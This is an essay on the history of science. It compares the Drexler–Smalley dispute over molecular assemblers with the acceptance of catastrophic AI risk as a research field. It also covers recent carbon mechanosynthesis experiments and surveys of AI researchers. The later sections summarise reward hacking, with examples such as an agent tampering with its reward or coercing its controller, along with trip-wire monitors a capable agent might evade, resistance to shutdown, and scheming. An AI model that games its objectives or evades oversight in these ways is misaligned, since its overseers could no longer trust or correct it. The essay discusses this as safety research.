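The exchange ran in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). It began with an open letter in which Drexler said he had never proposed handling atoms one at a time. His machines would position reactive molecules. When a molecule reacts, most of its atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place without fingers. He pointed to two examples in cells that have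 no fingers: enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins by joining amino acids in a set order.

This reply refutes Smalley's 2001 argument as he stated it. If every atom near a reaction needed its own arm, ribosomes could not work. Smalley insisted that fingers would fail with larger building blocks too, but he agreed that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry. He then asked where such a machine would get its enzymes, and how it would replace damaged ones and correct its errors. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make anything unstable in water. Biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. A machine with the same limits could not make a laser or a computer memory.

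Smalley's claim about enzymes was a little too strong. The National Research Council's later review, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), notes that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. Smalley had also misread Drexler's letter, which offered enzymes as proof that precise chemistry needs no fingers but did not say that Drexler's machines would contain enzymes.

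Drexler's second letter described a dry factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Molecules would meet only where the machine brought them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. While the machine held the molecules aligned, their natural vibration would make them collide at a favourable angle more than a trillion times a second. Other groups of atoms fixed around the site could imitate the effects of a solvent or catalyst. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose something else to build. Drexler expected each device to perform millions of operations a second, as reliably as the switching in a computer, and said that the analysis in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny.

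Smalley answered that a robot arm pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The right product forms only if all the atoms involved pass through a particular series of arrangements, and an arm controls only a few of their movements. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The dispute depends on the length of that list, and neither man could settle it on paper. Drexler's appeal to a decade of scrutiny was weak, since Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, judged that the validity of his technical writings had largely gone unexamined in detail. In 2004 The New Atlantis counted it in Drexler's favour that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him, but a calculation can easily go unrefuted if few people check it. Smalley moved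 from not having seen a convincing argument to declaring that such an assembler "cannot be built". In their exchange, neither man mentioned an experiment from earlier the same year, in which Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan had used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others into the gaps, by mechanical force alone.

### What the letters were doing

Much of the exchange is about chemistry, but some of it attacks the other man's honesty or competence. The table sorts the main passages.

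| Writer | Passage | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley | A reaction involves more atoms than any set of fingers could control | The claim |
| Drexler | The designs position whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another | The claim |
| Smalley | Enzyme chemistry needs water and cannot make metals or silicon crystals | The claim |
| Drexler | Holding molecules in position prevents most unwanted reactions | The claim |
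| Drexler | Smalley misrepresents the work and apparently fears for research funding | Smalley's honesty and motives |
| Smalley | Drexler has given no working strategy, so he implicitly agrees that the idea fails | The claim, then the person: he treats a missing plan as a confession |
| Smalley | Drexler is "in a pretend world" | Drexler's competence |
| Smalley | "You and people around you have scared our children" | A group and its effect on the public |

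In the last of these passages, which closes the exchange, Smalley describes recently speaking to about 700 school students near Houston and reading the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the writers thought self-replicating robots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. He asked other chemists to join him in telling children that no such monster would exist. This was kind if he was right about the chemistry, but it also asked a profession to unite against a group, which makes it expulsion in Gieryn's sense. Smalley's tone had changed quickly from his first letter, which apologised for any offence and offered Drexler his respect and thanks.

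Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing in both his letters, but Smalley did not respond to the request in either reply. The magazine published the exchange on 1 December 2003. Two days later, the president signed the Act, after Congress had dropped such a study from it.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, hold the magazine partly responsible. They call such publications "para-scientific" media because the publications have close ties to scientific journals but also address other kinds of expert. In their account, both men used the magazine to draw boundaries, and its staff used both men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two polarised views. The controversy attracted readers and later influenced policy and research agendas.

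The layout of the feature fits this reading. Baum asked a yes-or-no question, whether assemblers are physically possible, and the headline described a case for and a case against. But Drexler had written his open letter before the magazine took it up, so the editors did not create the quarrel. They left out the middle ground, where several specialists stood. In 2015 the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed some of them for *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short investigation that uses a newer name for much the same proposal. Most of them found some form of it plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones doubted that engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones that Drexler ultimately wanted.

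Some evidence suggests that the exclusion also affected policy. In its report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell checked the report's two pages on the subject and found that they cited the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, a paper Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist.

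### The review of 2006

The National Research Council's review committee was asked only about self-assembly. It held a workshop in February 2005 and concluded that self-assembly could make both materials and devices. Manufacturers already used the method to make semi-permeable membranes and simple medical sensors. The committee then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

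The committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough because it has no way to correct errors. If each part goes into place correctly 999 times in 1,000, a product with 1,000 parts will come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex manufacturing therefore needs ways to catch or prevent mistakes, as living cells have, and Drexler's machines would need them too.

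On those machines the committee separated what theorists could calculate from what anyone could predict. A chemist with a computer can show that a proposed structure would be stable once it existed. That doesn't tell anyone how to build it, because the tools for building it do not exist either. The committee listed four things that nobody could reliably predict:

- the range of reactions such systems could eventually carry out
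- their error rates
- their speed
- their thermodynamic efficiency, meaning how little energy they would waste

Nobody could therefore say with confidence how complex or perfect the products might become, or which route for research was best.

GiveWell noted that the reviewers did not identify a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. They acknowledged that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets. They also said the work lay outside the mainstream of both science and engineering and was not yet a research plan. They recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the theory. The first task would be to choose a few basic experiments on which the long-term goals depended.

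This seems the fairest verdict available at the time, but it supports only part of the exclusion. Drexler asked for a coordinated engineering effort to build a factory, and an agency had good reason to refuse while nobody had demonstrated the basic steps. The committee's findings gave no reason to refuse small grants for testing those steps, or to treat the people who proposed them as a menace.

### What governments paid for afterwards

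A little funding did follow. In the United States, the Battelle Memorial Institute led a project that produced a technology roadmap in 2007 for "productive nanosystems", meaning nanoscale systems that make atomically specified products under the control of a program. Several national laboratories hosted the work, but the roadmap was a plan and did not fund experiments.

Britain went further in 2007, when its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council began to fund projects on the software control of matter, including work towards assemblers modelled on the ribosome. The next year Moriarty won a grant of about $3.1 million to attempt mechanosynthesis in the laboratory. The government was paying a physicist who had doubts about Drexler's larger claims to test the basic ones, which is close to what the American reviewers had advised.

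In June 2015 GiveWell found no focused research effort on atomically precise manufacturing, although some scientists were doing relevant work for other reasons. The US Energy Department held a workshop on the subject that year and later supported some research. The annual federal budget for nanotechnology as a whole was more than $1.5 billion. Jones estimated that atomically precise manufacturing would grow significantly as a field with about $150 million over ten years, or roughly one percent of that budget each year.

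### Placing carbon by position

The closest thing to an answer on Smalley's list has come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. It has money from the Canadian government and from its parent, the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its scientists introduced their method in December 2025 in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025). A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. In the company's version, a flat silicon chip replaces the tip, and tall molecules stand on the surface below it. Each molecule can image the chip and also react with it.

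Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon to the chip. They worked at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They coated the chip with hydrogen and then knocked off two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, which left a pair of reactive spots.
2. They chose a molecule that carried two carbon atoms on top of a germanium atom, and removed the iodine atom that capped the carbon.
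3. They switched off the voltage and moved the chip towards the molecule, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until a bond formed between carbon and silicon.
4. They pulled back. The bond between germanium and carbon broke, and the carbon pair stayed on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also added carbon to carbon, making four-atom chains that nobody had reported before. Their most elaborate sequence built two such chains side by side in four transfers, each with a success rate between 84 and 97 percent. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 70 percent chance of finishing the pattern without a mistake.

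In the companion paper *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team then redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon so that the top would hold on more tightly. The new molecule removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size, and could remove some stray atoms the same way.

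These results count against Smalley's strongest claims. The tool released its carbon most of the time, so stickiness is not a fundamental barrier. The reactions took place in a vacuum, without an enzyme or any liquid. The researchers raised their success rates much as Drexler had said a designer could, by changing the atoms around the site or the design of the tool. The molecular tools also grew out of work on Drexler's side of the debate. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on such designs for decades, co-authored both papers.

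Smalley's list is still short, though. The company has shown how to remove hydrogen, add pairs of carbon atoms and remove silicon. Blue and colleagues report that, with the original molecule on bare silicon, they could aim for specific arrangements only over about five steps or fewer. Even at 93 percent success per step, a 100-step product would come out right about once in 1,000 tries without error correction. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler projected more than a million operations a second for each device. Cowie and colleagues base their success rates on 351 attempts, which such a device would complete in about a third of a millisecond. The results are far from a factory or a machine that copies itself. The company treats its data as intellectual property and has filed patents, so outsiders will need to repeat the experiments to learn how well the method works in other labs.

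### Why the field stayed small

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thought both fields might have damaged their own prospects. Their advocates courted a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of the neighbouring sciences that were their most natural sources of talent and money. Chemists and cryobiologists (who study living tissue at low temperatures) resented the attention, which some wrongly suspected had brought the newcomers substantial funding, and they responded with boundary work.

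Muehlhauser's examples of that boundary work come from cryonics. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed society bylaws to keep them out, and denied promotion to colleagues with links to cryonics. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that the cryonicist who gave this account may be biased. He gives no similar list for molecular manufacturing, where the record contains insults and a lost study but no comparable campaign.

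He also admits that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth of both fields. These two cases cannot settle the matter because both combined early publicity with claims that most specialists found implausible. A better test would include a field with equally brash advocates but a sound technical basis. His order of events is also slightly wrong. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, before his popular book, although his full analysis came six years after the book.

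Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility, and about which route to take, was holding up progress. Jones told GiveWell that the science was simply very hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects had trouble getting money. The Ottawa experiments give each of them some support. They needed extreme cold, a very high vacuum, purpose-made molecules and dozens of scientists, and they built on three decades of other people's work with scanning microscopes. American officials could not have obtained all of this in 2003 by treating Drexler more politely. But the experiments also needed a sponsor who would pay for mechanosynthesis as a goal in its own right, and such sponsors were scarce in the United States.

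The difficulty of building a nanofactory therefore seems to be the main reason nobody has one, though exclusion better explains why so few people were testing the first steps.

### Three possible costs

The largest possible loss from the exclusion, and the least certain, is the technology itself. Drexler told GiveWell in 2015 that a form of atomically precise manufacturing able to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. Moriarty and Jones thought it was further off. Nobody made the investment, so Drexler's forecast went untested. Cheap desktop factories count as a loss only if the long list of reactions exists and engineers could have made those reactions fast and accurate enough to use.

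There is better evidence for a loss of knowledge. Experiments could have begun to show which reactions work by position alone, and a clear failure would have given officials a reason to stop worrying. The instruments were partly ready. The National Research Council recorded that by 2006 physicists could already remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, which is how the Ottawa team prepares its chips. It is impossible to say how many years an early programme would have saved. The feasibility study that Congress dropped would probably not have saved many by itself, because the reviewers who examined the question concluded that calculations could not answer it.

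Excluding molecular manufacturing also held back preparation for its risks. Grey goo dominated the public argument, but by 2015 even Drexler considered other dangers more pressing, and he said that runaway replicators could not arise by accident. GiveWell was more concerned that nanofactories would let a state or a small group make new weapons quickly and cheaply, including drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. It found that scholars of nanotechnology's ethics and law wrote mostly about nanomaterials and hardly at all about this risk. Smalley's promise that there would be no monster did not address it, because a nanofactory could make weapons for its owner without running out of control.

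So far the neglect has probably done little harm, since the dangerous machines do not exist. GiveWell doubted that policy research would achieve much before scientists agreed on what was feasible. The people it interviewed thought that anyone following the field closely would very likely notice dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government developed them in secret. Few organisations could follow the field that closely. The Foresight Institute, the largest non-profit group whose accounts GiveWell found, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

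## Why catastrophic AI risk was admitted when molecular manufacturing was not

In 2013 catastrophic AI risk was about as marginal a research subject as molecular manufacturing. The best-known institute studying AI risk worked outside the universities, and a panel of leading AI researchers had suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Ten years later the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Drexler's molecular manufacturing never gained comparable standing, although its supporters had also promised abundance and warned that the technology might destroy humanity.

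### Outside the universities

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in a 1960 essay that more capable machines could come to dominate people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's concern about extinction to that period.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly escape human control. He also wrote for a popular audience, including a book-length piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit these writings with their decision to join the field. In 2003, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known illustration of this danger, a machine whose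 only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys everything people value to make more.

Most academics stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Both described a reaction to the people involved more than to any particular claim.

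### The panel of 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include the machine learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Dietterich, but nobody from Yudkowsky's institute.

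Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that members expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The chairs attributed such ideas to futurists and science-fiction authors. One subgroup suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The chairs gave no reasons for that estimate in the interim report, though they mentioned that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

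The panel did leave room for research. Some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood, and the panel generally supported better ways to verify how complex systems behave. Molecular manufacturing got no such encouragement from the leading chemists of its day.

The members applied different standards of evidence to different dangers. They recommended research against malicious software that might learn about its victims, "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts", but advised reassurance about loss of control. The two dangers differed somewhat, because criminals were already writing malicious software in 2009, while no machine had yet escaped its operators.

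In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. Researchers had spent decades building planning and reasoning methods that assumed someone would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Once computers could see and hear, those methods became useful in the real world. Selman remembered the 2009 view as a call for careful study without urgency, which is milder than the advice to publicise how unlikely the dangers were.

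### A book, a meeting and the first grants

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that people might be unable to stop or correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves if its goals were even slightly wrong. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, partly because some people ignored the subject or "considered [it] science fiction". The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching a roughly human level. These were guesses, but they made it harder to claim that only outsiders took the possibility seriously.

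In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with extinction risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes the conference as a landmark for efforts to make AI safe and beneficial. An open letter on research priorities appeared the same month, and 8,600 people had signed it by June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues cited it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

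The letter was about how society could gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Almost any AI researcher could sign that, much as almost any chemist could work under a definition of nanotechnology based on size. Its drafters even named the 2009 panel as a forerunner. The difference was that chemists and officials had broadened nanotechnology without Drexler, whereas people worried about extinction helped to broaden AI safety and then had money to distribute. Elon Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial, according to an announcement cited in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023).

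Many specialists remained unimpressed. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng dismissed the whole subject as premature, whereas Smalley had said that Drexler's robots would never come. Because Ng allowed that the problem might arise one day, a researcher who agreed with him in 2015 could take up the subject later without admitting to a mistake.

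### Catastrophe recast as accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from inside mainstream machine learning. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, whether the result is a broken vase or a disaster.

Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They kept the badly specified goal, removed the superintelligence, and asked where in the design of an ordinary learning system things could go wrong. Their answer was a list of five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

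- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going straight through is quicker.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** nobody has time to check every decision, such as which stray objects are rubbish and which belong to someone.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
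- **Distributional shift:** habits that worked in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

For each problem it described, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that a laboratory could start at once. An experiment on side effects might ask an agent to move a block through a simulated room full of vases, and test whether it learned to avoid them without being explicitly told to.

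"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also drew a boundary. Its review of related work placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", described MIRI's work as more philosophical, and contrasted it with the paper's own "empirical study of practical safety problems". But this was far gentler than Steven Block's advice that nanotechnologists divorce themselves from the lunatic fringe. The paper cites the futurists' work on several of its five problems. Its acknowledgements thank people at MIRI, as well as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. A grant from the Future of Life Institute had supported Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors.

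### What the recasting did to reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a designer writes a formal objective as a stand-in for what they want, and the system finds an easy way to maximise it that defeats the designer's purpose. Amodei and colleagues cited real examples. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Agents trained on video games had won by exploiting glitches.

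The paper traces the problem to several general causes. A robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its reward has to depend on an imperfect measure of success. A measure that tracks success under normal conditions can also fail once a system optimises it hard. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with clean offices, may pour the bleach down the drain. The reward must also exist physically, in a sensor or a computer, where a capable agent could tamper with it.

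Much of the original worry survived when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recast it as reward hacking, which works by the same mechanism as Bostrom's paperclip machine. The paper expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. It noted that if a person controls the reward, an agent that learns to tamper with it has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. One safeguard it proposed was a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, so that any attempt to exploit it would raise an alarm. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

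"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" largely left out three parts of the argument for catastrophe. The first was scale, since it called small accidents a very concrete threat but said the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. The second was why an agent with almost any goal might try to gain power or resist being switched off. The paper said little about this and mentioned the shutdown problem only in passing. The third was Bostrom's fear of a system so capable that its first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. The paper said that designers of today's simple systems can often correct reward hacking as they go along.

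An experiment on a game-playing agent can therefore show how often reward hacking occurs and which remedies reduce it, but not whether a much more capable agent would do something irreversible. This gap helped the subject gain acceptance, because a doctoral student could study reward hacking without taking any position on extinction. It also lets a sceptic accept every result and still reject the forecast.

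The recasting stayed closer to the original concern than Congress's change to the nanotechnology study, which replaced Drexler's mechanism with a different one. Reward hacking in a small system is a mild form of the mechanism that worried Bostrom, and a reliable way to prevent it would weaken his argument.

Some critics think the accident framing also left out too much. This framing classifies failures by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five definitions with real cases and looks for what the categories miss. A definition based on the designer's intentions barely covers harm from a system that does exactly what its designer wanted.

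Even so, acceptance came slowly. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a "nascent research community" with no conference of its own, although workshops on it had become regular at the big machine learning conferences.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The community had meanwhile been building its own institutions. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined them in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good), longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly), and the study of existential risk.

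They looked at four kinds of activity. Online forums and career advisers recruit people and direct them towards jobs. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive, which affects how urgent the work seems. Researchers write papers on making models safer, many of which circulate on the forums. Prize competitions offer money for work on problems the community considers important. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice, and then read safety papers on its forums.

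In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Some of the money freed computer science professors from teaching for a term, and Ahmed thought recipients did not always ask what ideas lay behind it. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew.

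Transformer reports that to join the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, a writer must earn the trust of existing members, and that a job in the field is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, they said that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

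*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reads the study as a warning about a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes rules for publishing evidence so that outsiders can challenge the community's claims. The study describes how the community holds together but does not assess whether its claims are correct. The community's methods of growth are also not unusual. In the study that also covered molecular nanotechnology, Open Philanthropy found that funders of young fields had often succeeded with workshops, fellowships and new research centres. American bioethics began with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, and it took over much of the authority that doctors had held over medical ethics.

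### Extinction returns to the argument

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bill Gates, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 paper on accidents, signed as head of Anthropic.

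Unlike the paper, which explained the mechanisms but left out extinction, the statement warned of extinction without giving a mechanism, probability or evidence. It relied on the reputations of its signatories. Officials took the warning seriously. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) record in *AI going rogue?* that the president of the European Commission repeated it to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who has warned of catastrophe, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. The Foresight Institute, by contrast, had played down its warnings in 2004 so that people would take it seriously.

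### Five explanations

The two subjects differed in at least five ways that might explain why one gained admission and the other did not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Molecular manufacturing | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money independent of the established field | A subject can grow before specialists accept it, and grows faster with larger gifts | Small donations; the Foresight Institute had about $814,000 in 2013 | $10 million from Musk in 2015, then much more from Open Philanthropy |
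| A working system to experiment on | Acceptance comes when such systems appear, and comes first for questions they can answer | No assembler; a few experiments on moving single atoms | Learning systems that were already exploiting flaws in their objectives by 2016 |
| Allies with high standing | Acceptance follows endorsements from leaders of the field | Smalley, a Nobel laureate, led the opposition | Stuart Russell of Berkeley by 2015; Hinton and Bengio by 2023 |
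| Demonstrations that outsiders can check | Sceptics change their minds after seeing results for themselves | Calculations that few people examined | Agents that cheated at games; chatbots that anyone could try from late 2022 |
| Companies with an interest in the subject | Industry supports work that helps its products and resists work that restricts them | A trade association asked Senate staff to change the feasibility study | Company researchers helped write the 2016 paper; company heads signed the 2023 statement |

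All five factors favour AI, so comparing the cases cannot show which mattered most. The order of events within each case is more useful.

Private money alone did not bring acceptance. Donors supported both MIRI and the Foresight Institute for years while most specialists ignored the two organizations. The larger gifts of 2015 did help, since they paid for some of Christiano's work, but they arrived as machine perception was improving, and that progress may have persuaded the donors too. The field kept growing after it lost Bankman-Fried's money in 2022, so it did not depend on him, but this is only a rough test of the role of private money because other donors stayed.

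The arrival of working AI systems explains the timing better. Researchers rejected the danger in 2009 and began to accept it within about five years, and the chair who recorded both attitudes named technical progress as the main reason. This explanation also correctly predicts that problems a laboratory could study, such as reward hacking, would gain acceptance first. Britain's grant to Philip Moriarty for mechanosynthesis fits too, because he had a question he could answer with his instruments. If the explanation is right, the Ottawa company's success in placing carbon atoms should bring mechanosynthesis more attention from surface chemists, whatever they think of nanofactories.

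Hinton's and Bengio's public warnings came too late to explain the 2015 grants or the 2016 paper. They fit the surge in politicians' interest after 2023 much better. Russell's support came early enough to matter, and he founded a research centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. But support from leading scientists is partly a result of other causes, because they tend to join once the evidence or the technology has changed.

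In AI, demonstrations are nearly impossible to separate from working systems, since anyone with access to a system can produce a demonstration. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed researchers' views of progress towards human-level AI. The release showed them what the technology could do, but not a loss of control. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour are more controversial. Transformer quotes a research team that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the overconfident ape language research of fifty years ago.

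The companies' role is the hardest to assess because they were never fully independent of the community. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders had a long history in the circles that first worried about superintelligence. If that is right, the companies' interest grew partly out of the concern and cannot be a separate cause of its success. Some evidence suggests that companies are selective about the subject. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides, but this is one anonymous account.

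Corporate funding may also have mattered, regardless of the companies' views. Nanotechnologists depended on Congress for funding and feared a public backlash. In 2015 much of the leading AI research was privately funded, so a public scare threatened it less, and its researchers had less reason to disown the people raising the alarm.

This evidence suggests that working AI systems largely determined when catastrophic AI risk was accepted as a research subject and in what form, and that donors had already funded people who were ready to use the opportunity. Famous allies and company heads then took the subject from conferences to governments.

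Muehlhauser suggested that early publicity and scorn for neighbouring scientists held molecular nanotechnology back. AI safety comes close to providing the missing test of that suggestion. Yudkowsky's circle had plenty of both publicity and scorn, and the field grew anyway, so those habits are not enough to prevent a field from developing. They may still have slowed it down. Those who won over machine learning researchers in 2016 wrote politely, in the vocabulary of machine learning, and were mostly not the early popularisers.

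Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), had a stake in the answer. It published his study and was a main funder of AI safety, and it has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Muehlhauser said openly that he chose cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as it looked in mid-2016. A funder has good reason to want an honest account of how fields fail, but it may also focus on causes it can influence, such as the manners of the people it supports. The study appeared ten months after *Concrete Problems*, so it can't have inspired the recasting.

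### What AI researchers think

The most widely cited figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that on a different question, which assumed that AI would eventually outperform people at every task, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

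Some researchers object to the survey itself. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, liked some of the questions but thought there should have been careful analysis of the risks instead of questions about how much to worry.

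A larger survey from University College London seems to point the other way. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk did not reach the top ten concerns and that only 3 percent were most worried about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that 4 percent of those invited responded to the London survey, compared with 15 percent for its own, though both rates are low and AI Impacts is judging a rival survey. The results are also compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation.

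*Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. This unfamiliarity is not evidence that the field's claims are true, because scientists reject many subjects without learning their vocabulary. Safety researchers can still take it to mean that the sceptics have not considered the argument.

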